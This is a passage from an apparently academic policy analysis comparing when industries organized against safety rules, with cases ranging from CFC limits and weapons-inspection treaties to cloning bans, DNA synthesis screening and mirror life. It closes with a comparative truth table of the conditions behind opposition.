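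Vormedal and Meckling distinguish sincere support, which matches a firm's economic interests, from strategic support, which includes the hedging Meckling described earlier. DuPont's position in 1986 looks mostly strategic, because it wanted a limit but resisted cuts. By 1991, after investing heavily in substitutes, it was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and this support was probably sincere. It did not get everything it wanted, because Congress taxed the extra profits on CFCs and restricted HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone. DuPont also lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning.

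After the fight over CFCs, the Alliance continued under a new name, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. In 2002 it urged the Bush administration to keep to the Montreal Protocol, according to ACHR News' *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol* (2002). It has continued to prefer international policy to a patchwork of local rules, according to the Climate Initiatives Platform's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy*. The group still disliked rules that bind only some competitors, even after it changed its view of CFCs.

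### Why chemical makers accepted weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production and stockpiling of chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit private factories to check compliance. Countries began signing it in 1993, and the US Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had supported it for years. One executive who lobbied for it complained that senators were always surprised that the industry supported the treaty, according to Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*.

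The industry had serious doubts at first. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, a leader of the association's work on the treaty, warned that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". The association spent years helping to write the inspection rules instead of opposing the treaty. It tried out the reporting forms and held practice inspections. In 1997 its president, Frederick Webber, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) hearing that the trade secrets problem was solved. Each plant subject to routine inspection could negotiate an agreement on what inspectors would see, and an inspector who leaked information would be personally liable.

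The burden was also small. About 2,000 plants would have to send in declarations, but more than 90 per cent would only fill in a simple form. About 200 would also face inspections, and the Commerce Department expected about 40 routine visits a year to American commercial sites.

Staying out of the treaty would have cost the industry money, because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join. Webber estimated that $500 million to $600 million in trade a year was at risk. He had earlier described the $600 million as lost exports, but the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, made him concede that it included imports. Even with that correction, the potential loss gave the companies a reason to want their own government bound by the treaty, much as DuPont wanted its foreign rivals bound by the ozone treaty.

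Organized opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention came mainly from conservative politicians and think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation. Senator Jesse Helms argued that large companies could absorb the paperwork while small ones would suffer, and cited Donald Rumsfeld's remark that such rules act as a barrier to entry. His argument resembles George Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, but there was little evidence for it in this case. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that an association of more than 260 mostly small chemical firms also supported the treaty. A pipe manufacturer who testified against the treaty turned out not to be covered by it.

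The stronger objection was that inspections could reveal secrets. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical in Houston worried that a visitor could copy a process by seeing how the equipment was arranged and what temperature it ran at. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory described a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant, where samples taken outside the building revealed classified information. Webber's answer covered routine visits, but Bailey was more concerned about challenge inspections, which follow an accusation of cheating. The association apparently thought such inspections would be rare enough to accept.

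### Why drug companies resisted biological inspections

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's main trade association, also supported the chemical treaty in 1997, as did the biotechnology industry's association. Their resistance to biological inspections therefore can't have come from a general dislike of arms control.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system for checking that countries comply. In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would add one. In a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted a stronger protocol, PhRMA's representatives accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheating. The two sides disagreed about routine visits to plants not suspected of cheating (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, *Implementing the Biological Weapons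 Convention Protocol in the United States*, 2000). PhRMA thought these visits were not worth the risk to trade secrets and companies' reputations. It also wanted to require a three-quarters vote before any investigation could start, according to Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*.

Biological secrets are easier to steal than most chemical ones because an inspector who takes a sample of a bacterium can grow it, whereas one who takes a sample of a chemical may learn what it is but still has to work out how to make it. Congress recognized the problem in a 1999 law, which noted that one strain can represent a large part of a company's investment. Less obvious facts could also be valuable, such as a plant's total capacity, which a competitor might use to estimate sales.

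The drug companies worried less about the number of visits than about a single visit going wrong. In January 1998 Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year worldwide, ten for each region, so the United States would have received at most ten. The chemical industry had accepted about 40. The drug companies also saw little benefit in the visits. Tucker notes that a few kilograms of dried anthrax could make an effective weapon, and that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. The same equipment is used to make vaccines and yogurt. A cheating country would probably hide such a small operation at an undeclared site, where a routine visit would never find it.

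Drug companies were used to regular FDA inspections, but they had little experience with foreign inspectors, and some of it was bad. In February 1994 a Russian delegation visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement about suspected weapons sites. The State Department handled the visit poorly, which made the industry more wary. Chemical companies had spent nearly 20 years working with their government on a treaty text they could test, but drug companies had much less to test because American agencies could not agree on a negotiating position until January 1998.

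On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the biological weapons protocol. He said that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" and would do little to deter cheats (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He argued that the chemical treaty was the wrong model because dangerous chemicals come from a limited number of recognizable plants, whereas the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of biological facilities that might be relevant. Dando and Whitby (2025) recall that he later called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations.

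The drug industry's objections probably contributed to this decision, but they explain only part of it. PhRMA had asked for a protocol without routine visits, whereas Mahley said that no change to the text would be enough. The government also had its own secrets in its biodefence laboratories. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had wanted weaker inspections since the 1990s, and the Pentagon doubted that anyone could verify the ban. Supporters of the protocol replied that its confidentiality provisions were strong, and an Arms Control Association article published before the decision warned that rejection would be "a stunning mistake".

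The talks collapsed that summer. Three years later the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the industry to plan trial inspections of biological plants. According to CSIS, earlier groups of industry experts had disputed the view that monitoring must expose trade secrets. The chemical industry had run its trial inspections while governments were still writing the treaty, so it could change the text when it found a problem.

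## Which restrictions on new technologies met almost no organized resistance?

The drug companies that resisted biological inspections did not oppose the ban on germ weapons itself. A few other restrictions on new technologies have met similarly little resistance. No lasting organization fought for blinding laser weapons or for cloning human babies, and by late 2026 none had formed against screening synthetic DNA orders or against a ban on "mirror" bacteria. An absence of opposition is harder to document than a campaign, so the best evidence comes from places where opponents would have had to appear, such as treaty conferences and legislative hearings.

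### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some beams could also blind anyone who looked towards them. At two United Nations meetings in 1988, Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers against people. Neither attempt found support, according to an American legal memorandum in the casebook of the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross).

In 1995 several groups still had reason to object to a ban on blinding laser weapons. IPS, a news agency, named eight countries that were researching the weapons, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. That May the campaign group Human Rights Watch identified ten American laser programmes, including Dazer and Saber 203. More than twenty European countries supported a new Swedish proposal for a ban, but the US government opposed it.

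The most advanced American weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier would mount on a rifle. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that campaigners had obtained an Army legal review showing that it could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet. On 31 August the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reported that Norinco, a Chinese state company, had exhibited a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised its ability to injure eyesight.

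The American position then changed within weeks. The Pentagon had been reviewing its laser policy since it sent three experimental lasers to Somalia that January. In September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System shortly before governments voted on the ban. They adopted it on 13 October at a conference in Vienna to review a 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

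The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) was narrow enough for armies to accept. It prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to permanently blind the naked eye, but governments may still develop and build them. It does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of other military uses, including attacks on optical equipment, so armies kept their rangefinders and targeting lasers.

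The known opponents of the ban on blinding laser weapons were governments. No contractors' association or veterans' group appears to have campaigned against it, although a company could have lobbied the Pentagon quietly. Most of the detailed accounts come from the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, which both supported the ban. They would have had good reason to publicize an arms-industry campaign, so its absence from their accounts is some evidence that there wasn't one. Contractors also had little to gain from a campaign, because their only American customer had given up the weapon. Soldiers were unlikely allies because they especially fear being blinded in combat.

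### Cloning for birth and cloning for research

Scientists clone a mammal by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. The egg then develops into an embryo. In cloning for birth, they would place a human embryo made this way in a womb. In research cloning, they take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, hoping to grow tissue that matches a patient. The announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997 made both kinds of cloning seem possible in people.

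Infertile couples and fertility doctors might have defended cloning for birth, but only a few enthusiasts did. In March 2001 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos and the head of Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, told a House subcommittee about their plans to clone a baby. A New York activist had founded a group called the Clone Rights United Front. None of them won the support of a patients' organization or gained a significant ally in Congress, and about nine in ten Americans told pollsters that human cloning was wrong.

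Research cloning, by contrast, had a large and capable lobby. On 31 July 2001 the House voted 265–162 for a bill from Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, that would have banned cloning for research as well as for birth. A scientist who cloned an embryo for research could have gone to prison for ten years. Coghill reported in BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that the House also voted 249–178 against an alternative from James Greenwood of Pennsylvania, which would have banned only cloning for birth.

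By April 2002 the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research had roughly 70 member associations, companies and universities, according to National Journal. Its allies included Connie Mack, a former Republican senator who had opposed abortion and whose family had suffered from cancer. Biotechnology executives visited about 20 undecided senators to ask them to ban cloning for birth and allow research cloning, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Cloning lobbying continues in US*. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, had already argued under President Clinton that cloning bills would restrict unrelated research. BIO objected in *A Ban on Therapeutic Cloning Hurts American Science* that Congress would be criminalizing biotechnology research for the first time.

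The campaign also used television. In 2002 it brought back Harry and Louise, the couple from advertisements against Clinton's health plan, to discuss research cloning. "Is it cloning?" Harry asks, and Louise answers, "No ... just lifesaving cures", according to California Healthline's *'Harry and Louise' Ads Return to Lobby Against Ban On Human Cloning*. Her answer was misleading, because research cloning begins by making a cloned embryo. It also suggests that the campaign's strategists thought they would lose if viewers connected the research with cloning babies.

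The cloning debate is an unusually good test of how a rule's breadth creates opponents, because both proposed bans covered the same technique and came before the same Congress. The research coalition accepted a ban on cloning for birth, which none of its members wanted to do, but fought a ban that also covered cloning for research. The broader ban threatened work that universities wanted to do and treatments that patients hoped for.

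However, the narrower ban had its own organized opponents. Anti-abortion groups objected that it would let scientists create and then destroy embryos. National Journal reported in December 2001 that these groups had joined environmentalists and some supporters of abortion rights in backing the total ban. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, other critics, including feminists and human-rights activists, wanted to ban cloning for birth and halt research cloning indefinitely.

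Congress banned neither cloning for birth nor research cloning. The House passed Weldon's bill again in February 2003, but it stalled in the Senate both times. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research complained in *Patient, Medical Research Groups Express Disappointment with House Vote* (2003) that the vote had made a ban on cloning for birth impossible that year. The coalition's opponents could have made the same complaint about it. BIO then turned to the states. The Center for Public Integrity found that five legislatures were considering nearly identical bills to permit research cloning, and that California and New Jersey had already passed such laws.

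### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA online, and a supplier builds the sequence they send. In 2002 scientists in New York State showed that they could make live poliovirus from synthetic DNA alone. Screening reduces the danger. Software compares each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms, and staff check the customer before shipping any order that matches.

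DNA suppliers began screening orders before any government required it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the suppliers' motives partly to a badly drafted law. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so loosely that the ban arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a felony. In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that a journalist had ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible rules to be in place before something went wrong.

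Gene synthesis companies disagreed about how much screening they could afford. In 2009 two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automated check against a fixed list, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics thought it less effective than what many suppliers already did, and the two companies soon withdrew the proposal. That November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a common screening standard.

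Suppliers therefore had a trade body that could have fought regulation, but the leading firms supported regulation. Mandatory screening gives firms that already screen an advantage over those that would have to start, as in Kennard's model. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call the industry's support relatively rare and warn that strict rules could entrench the largest suppliers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require screening across the American market. Cotton's office listed Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters, along with Aclid, which sells screening services and so would gain customers.

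Small suppliers, makers of benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, and researchers who would face delays had more reason to object. In April 2026, for example, Biocom California, a trade association for biotechnology companies and research institutions, opposed a California bill, AB 1864, unless legislators amended it. According to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), Biocom objected to the power the bill gave the state health department, which it thought lacked the expertise, and to a requirement to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, instead of 200.

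Legislators removed the health department's power to write its own version of the rules and stated that the law would not regulate customers such as drug researchers, but they kept the threshold of 50. In June the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) listed the opposition as "None received". The Assembly had passed the bill 78–0, and it became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026).

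That list is the most direct evidence of a lack of opposition in any of the four cases, because the committee publishes the names of groups that write to object. It doesn't rule out private lobbying. Biocom may have disliked the threshold, but its position resembles ordinary bargaining over a bill more than a campaign to stop screening.

The current U.S. federal rule, a White House policy of 5 November 2026, will require anyone who receives federal money for life science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years. The nonproliferation group NTI explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded laboratories. *Biosecurity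 in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded institutions make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) quotes experts from a report in *Science*, most of whom wanted the new US policy on synthetic DNA to be stronger. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a terrorist could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the standards agency in charge would get enough money.

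A law requiring DNA screening across the whole market is widely supported but had not passed by November 2026, although two bipartisan bills were pending in Congress. In June, biologists, AI sceptics and the heads of leading AI companies signed a joint letter asking for one, published as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The delay shows that a rule can stall for years without organized opposition. The free-rider problem weakens its supporters too, and few voters have heard of DNA screening.

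The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The requirement would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Health ministers first debated the regulation on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Moran (2026), in *Industry calls for greater competitiveness incentives in EU Biotech Act*, reported that the industry supports the Act but wants more help to compete. Since the Act's main purpose is to strengthen European biotechnology, its support is weak evidence of what companies think of the screening rules alone.

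In New Zealand, a screening requirement has stalled because it is part of a bill that would also change the rules on genetically modified organisms. As with cloning, the wider bill attracted opponents who probably would not have opposed the screening requirement alone.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell made of such molecules. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might do so in ten to thirty years.

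In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how their alert spread through the scientific community. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognize the cells and that viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Drugs might protect some people, but could not plausibly protect wild plants, animals and ecosystems.

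The most likely opponents of a ban on mirror cells were the researchers trying to build them, and some of them helped to raise the alarm. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had taken early steps towards a mirror cell before biosecurity experts began to question the project, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. She then stopped and joined the scientists who wrote the warning. Like Paul Berg's group in 1974, these scientists asked for restraint in their own field.

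Scientists discussed mirror life in 2025 at Asilomar in February, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and in Manchester in September (Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025)). In October they met congressional staff in Washington (Vogel, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*). At Asilomar nobody argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. The standing organizations all favor restriction. One, the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, is drafting recommendations to prevent mirror life while allowing useful research on mirror molecules.

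Some scientists have objected individually. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science, and Zhu and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature (*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). In an article by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), a scientist named Perrin said the warning about mirror life had neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might work. Neither objection is a defence of building a mirror bacterium.

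But opponents of restrictions on mirror life have had nothing binding to fight. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and Britain's main research funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The lack of opposition is therefore weaker evidence here than it is for blinding lasers, which governments negotiated a ban on.

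A real rule would have to specify which steps toward mirror cells it covers. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce mirror drugs but would also bring mirror cells closer. A rule that covered only making living mirror cells would probably stay uncontroversial for some time. If it also covered the ribosome, Zhu's laboratory and others like it would have something to lose, as the universities did over research cloning.

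### Had nobody earned money yet?

The simplest explanation for the lack of resistance is that nobody was yet earning money from these technologies. This fits mirror life and cloning for birth well, but blinding lasers less well. Although no army was buying the lasers in large numbers, American contractors had development contracts and Norinco had a product to sell.

Two cases count against the idea that opposition depends on whether people already earn money from a technology. Almost nobody earned money from research cloning in 2001, yet it produced the largest coalition described here, because patients, universities and investors expected to gain from it later. DNA suppliers had paying customers, but the largest suppliers asked for regulation. Income matters when a rule threatens it, and people will also organize to protect income or treatments they only hope for.

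Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants inherit, gives the explanation more support. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of such editing. For years no company campaigned publicly to lift the ban.

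Even companies with a stake in gene editing supported restraint. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents firms developing cell and gene therapies, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November. The firms' therapies change only the patient's own cells, so they would lose nothing from a moratorium, and another scandal could hurt them by damaging gene editing's reputation.

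Undark (2026) names three start-ups that became publicly known in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. It also describes a meeting at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California, where enthusiasts discussed changing human heredity. Preventive announced $30 million in funding. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* names Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its backers. Some scientists also welcomed private money, including Paula Amato, a past president of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's critical account, *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

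These firms are not yet organized opposition, because they have no joint organization and have not publicly demanded a change in the law. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after about four months, although its co-founder Cathy Tie said she was starting another company. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, noted that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had said which diseases it would target. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, still argued for at least ten years without heritable editing, calling it medically unnecessary, unproven and ethically unsettled. There was almost no commercial interest in heritable editing in 2024, but a year later investors had $30 million at stake.

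## Which conditions separate the fights from the quiet cases?

A condition helps explain opposition only if it was more common where opponents organized than where they did not, so the quiet cases matter as much as the fights. Cigarette makers had few rivals, allies in Congress and a scientific dispute about the danger, and any of these could look like the cause of their campaign. Biologists in both the United States and Britain disagreed about the hazards of recombinant DNA in the same years, but only the Americans fought a law.

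### Which quiet cases count

The lack of a campaign against rules for mining the Moon in 1950 is no evidence about why people campaign, because nobody had anything to lose. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advised researchers to use a negative case, one in which the outcome did not occur, only if the outcome was possible. The sociologist Theda Skocpol compared the great social revolutions with Japan's Meiji Restoration, a political crisis that could have become a social revolution. She left out the United States in 1900, where a revolution was never likely.

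Deciding which quiet cases could have become fights takes judgment. Ragin, in *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, gives the example of protests against the austerity that the International Monetary Fund demands from indebted countries. A researcher could treat every poor country as a possible site of protest, or only those with large debts, or only those that had accepted harsh terms. Including every poor country supplies more cases but is misleading. Countries without debts have no protests against the Fund, so each one seems to confirm that debt causes protest.

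It is reasonable to count a case only if somebody proposed a binding safety rule and an identifiable group stood to lose money, work or a treatment it hoped for. This excludes mirror bacteria, because the people who might build them have had no binding rule to oppose. It also excludes heritable embryo editing before 2025, when there was almost no commercial interest in it. Cloning for birth barely qualifies, because only a few people wanted to do it.

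A paired comparison takes two similar qualifying cases that had different outcomes. Whatever the two share cannot explain the difference, which is the reasoning John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. A before-and-after comparison applies the same reasoning to one group at two dates. DuPont had the same nationality and much the same business in 1980 and 1986, so neither can explain why it stopped fighting limits on CFCs. No pair is perfectly matched, and in DuPont's case the science and the politics had also changed between the two dates.

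### The cases side by side

The entries below follow the observable signs listed with the seven conditions. "Disputed" means the evidence points both ways. Each row covers only the people the rule would bind, so the chemical weapons row covers chemical makers, not the senators who fought the treaty. The table omits e-cigarettes, virologists and grain-exporting governments because tobacco, biology and crops already weigh heavily in it.

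| Group and rule | Heavy cost | Few bearers | Shared cost | Winnable fight | Public following | Political allies | Disputed harm | Organized opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers, warning labels, 1964–65 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | **Yes** |
| Cigarette makers, FDA law, 2009 | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | **Disputed** |
| Biologists, recombinant DNA bill, US, 1977 | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
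| Biologists, recombinant DNA regulations, Britain, 1978 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | **No** |
| Seed and food companies, state labelling laws, US, 2012–15 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Seed and food companies, crop approvals, Europe, 1996–99 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | **Disputed** |
| Cryptocurrency firms, securities rules, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
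| CFC makers, American limits, 1980–81 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| CFC makers, worldwide limits, 1986–87 | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | **No** |
| Aircraft makers and airlines, federal licences, 1925–26 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Disputed | No | **No** |
| Barnstormers, federal licences, 1925–26 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No | **No** |
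| Space companies, passenger safety rules, 2004–24 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Chemical makers, chemical weapons treaty, 1993–97 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | **No** |
| Drug makers, biological inspections, 1995–2001 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Laser contractors, ban on blinding weapons, 1995 | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | **No** |
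| Scientists and patients, ban on research cloning, 2001–03 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | **Yes** |
| Would-be cloners, ban on cloning for birth, 2001–03 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | **No** |
| DNA suppliers, mandatory screening, 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | **No** |

Eight cases are clear fights, eight are clearly quiet, and two are in between. In one of those two, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the tobacco law in 2009 while Philip Morris supported it. In the other, seed companies in Europe had a trade association but ran no joint campaign.

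Social scientists call a table used in this way a truth table. A full truth table has a line for every possible combination of conditions (Rubinson and Ragin 2025, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*). Researchers then check whether the cases on each line had the same outcome. They look for necessary and sufficient conditions. Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, defines a necessary condition as one without which the outcome does not occur, and a sufficient condition as one that always leads to it. HIV infection, for example, is necessary for AIDS, but with modern treatment it is no longer sufficient.

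Seven yes-or-no conditions make 128 possible combinations, and 18 cases can fill at most 18 of them. Mello's example has proportionally fewer gaps. It is a study of 51 leaders whose countries had troops in Iraq, and with five conditions, the leaders filled 25 of the 32 possible combinations. Because at least 110 combinations are empty here, a pattern across the whole table only summarizes these cases, and close comparisons between rows are stronger evidence.

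### Four rows in detail

The chemical makers are the most informative quiet case because they had nearly everything a campaign needs: a strong association, a shared burden, an uncertain Senate vote, a committee chairman who was already attacking the treaty, and several outside experts who were doing the same. These five conditions were not enough to make the companies fight. They lacked only a heavy cost and a dispute about the harm.

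The drug makers fought routine inspections even though everybody agreed that germ weapons were dangerous, so agreement about the harm was not enough to prevent opposition. Like the chemical makers, they had no public following to draw on, but they were more afraid that inspectors would carry off their secrets. What each industry stood to lose is the most likely explanation for the difference between them, since they dealt with similar treaties in the same decade and country. The American government was also better prepared for the chemical talks, which probably helped.

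The cigarette makers of 2009 differ from the drug makers in only one column of the table. Philip Morris expected the new law to hold back its competitors, so the cost was not shared, and the industry divided. In all five rows where an important member of the group stood to gain or could adapt cheaply, the group did not form a united front. In the case of CFCs, the rule changed. American limits would have hurt DuPont while sparing its European rivals, but worldwide limits bound the rivals too.

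The barnstormers faced a heavy, shared burden from a bill that could have failed. But they worked alone and do not appear to have mounted any campaign. The few people who wanted to clone babies were in the same position. A heavy burden is not enough when the people who bear it are scattered. Patients who hoped for treatments from research cloning were scattered too, but biotechnology companies and universities already had the staff and money to build a coalition around them.

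These comparisons suggest that the three conditions about cost account for most of the difference between the fights and the quiet cases. Every quiet case has a plain "no" under at least one of heavy cost, few bearers and shared cost, and no clear fight has one under any of them. Olson, Wilson and Kennard gave reasons to expect this before anyone filled in the table, so the pattern is less likely to be a result of trying every combination.

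The quiet cases were quiet for different reasons. Five groups faced a low cost, three included a member that could gain, and two were scattered. DNA suppliers and the aircraft industry both faced a low cost and included a member that could gain. Mikkelsen (2017) warns in *Negative Case Selection* that the reasons something doesn't happen are not necessarily the reverse of the reasons it does. In aviation, for example, the low cost of licences explains why aircraft makers did not fight them, but the makers asked for licences because they wanted the public's trust.

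### Was the cost really heavy?

The finding about cost depends on whether five "disputed" costs count as heavy. Rubinson and Ragin call a condition almost always necessary when it is present in more than 90 per cent of the cases with the outcome. Heavy cost meets that threshold if the disputed entries are included, since all eight fights then had one, but otherwise only three did and the finding no longer holds.

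These groups are included because most of them had a recent warning of what a rule could do. Biologists had watched Cambridge stop its researchers' work for seven months. American food companies had seen European supermarkets drop modified ingredients once shoppers noticed them. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant had alarmed the drug makers, and cigarette companies remembered the cancer scare of 1953. Space companies had no such warning, and their case is the weakest of the five.

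So the condition is better described as a cost that the group had a concrete reason to fear. This version fits the cases better, but it is a revision made after seeing them, so only new cases can test it. It is also hard to apply, because opponents of any rule will say they are afraid.

As Ragin warns, adding irrelevant quiet cases can inflate a correlation. In the table's sixteen clear rows, the correlation between heavy cost and opposition is 0.67 if disputed costs count as heavy, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding fifty rules that threatened nobody and met no opposition would raise it to 0.83, although those rules contain no information about why people fight.

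### Winnable fights and political allies

All eight fights were winnable, as the argument about intermediate threats predicts, but so were five of the eight quiet cases. Randomly assigning the eight fights to the sixteen clear rows would put all of them on winnable rows about one time in ten. The equivalent figure for heavy cost, counting disputed entries, is about one in 78.

The test is weak partly because of how the cases were chosen. A study of responses to proposed rules will contain few hopeless fights and few rules that nobody expected to pass. Britain's recombinant DNA regulations are the only plain "no" in the column, since ministers already had the power to issue them, but their light cost alone would explain the quiet. No row combines a heavy, concentrated and shared cost with a clearly hopeless fight, so the cases don't show whether people in that position give up.

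Better evidence comes from following one industry over time. DuPont and the CFC users' alliance moved from resistance to negotiation when their own staff came to think American limits were inevitable. Most of the oil and gas industry did the same over methane. A campaign probably needs a winnable fight to last, but these cases do not prove it, because other things also changed in both, such as the price of finding methane leaks.

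Political allies seem to separate the fights from the quiet cases better than any other single condition, though campaigns often create those allies. All eight fights had an ally with power over the rule, and only one quiet case plainly did. If allies were assigned to cases at random, that split would occur about once in 1,400 tries. But cryptocurrency firms, for example, had some sympathizers in Congress in 2021 and far more after they began spending on elections. An ally also makes a fight winnable, so having an ally and having a winnable fight are overlapping conditions. Cause and effect are clearer for the cigarette makers, who could rely on legislators from tobacco-growing districts before they needed them.

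### What disputed harm contributes

Experts plainly disagreed about the danger in only two of the eight fights and two of the eight quiet cases. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole when DuPont accepted a limit on CFCs. Cryptocurrency firms, by contrast, organized a few months after FTX customers lost billions of dollars, when it was clear that an exchange could ruin its users.

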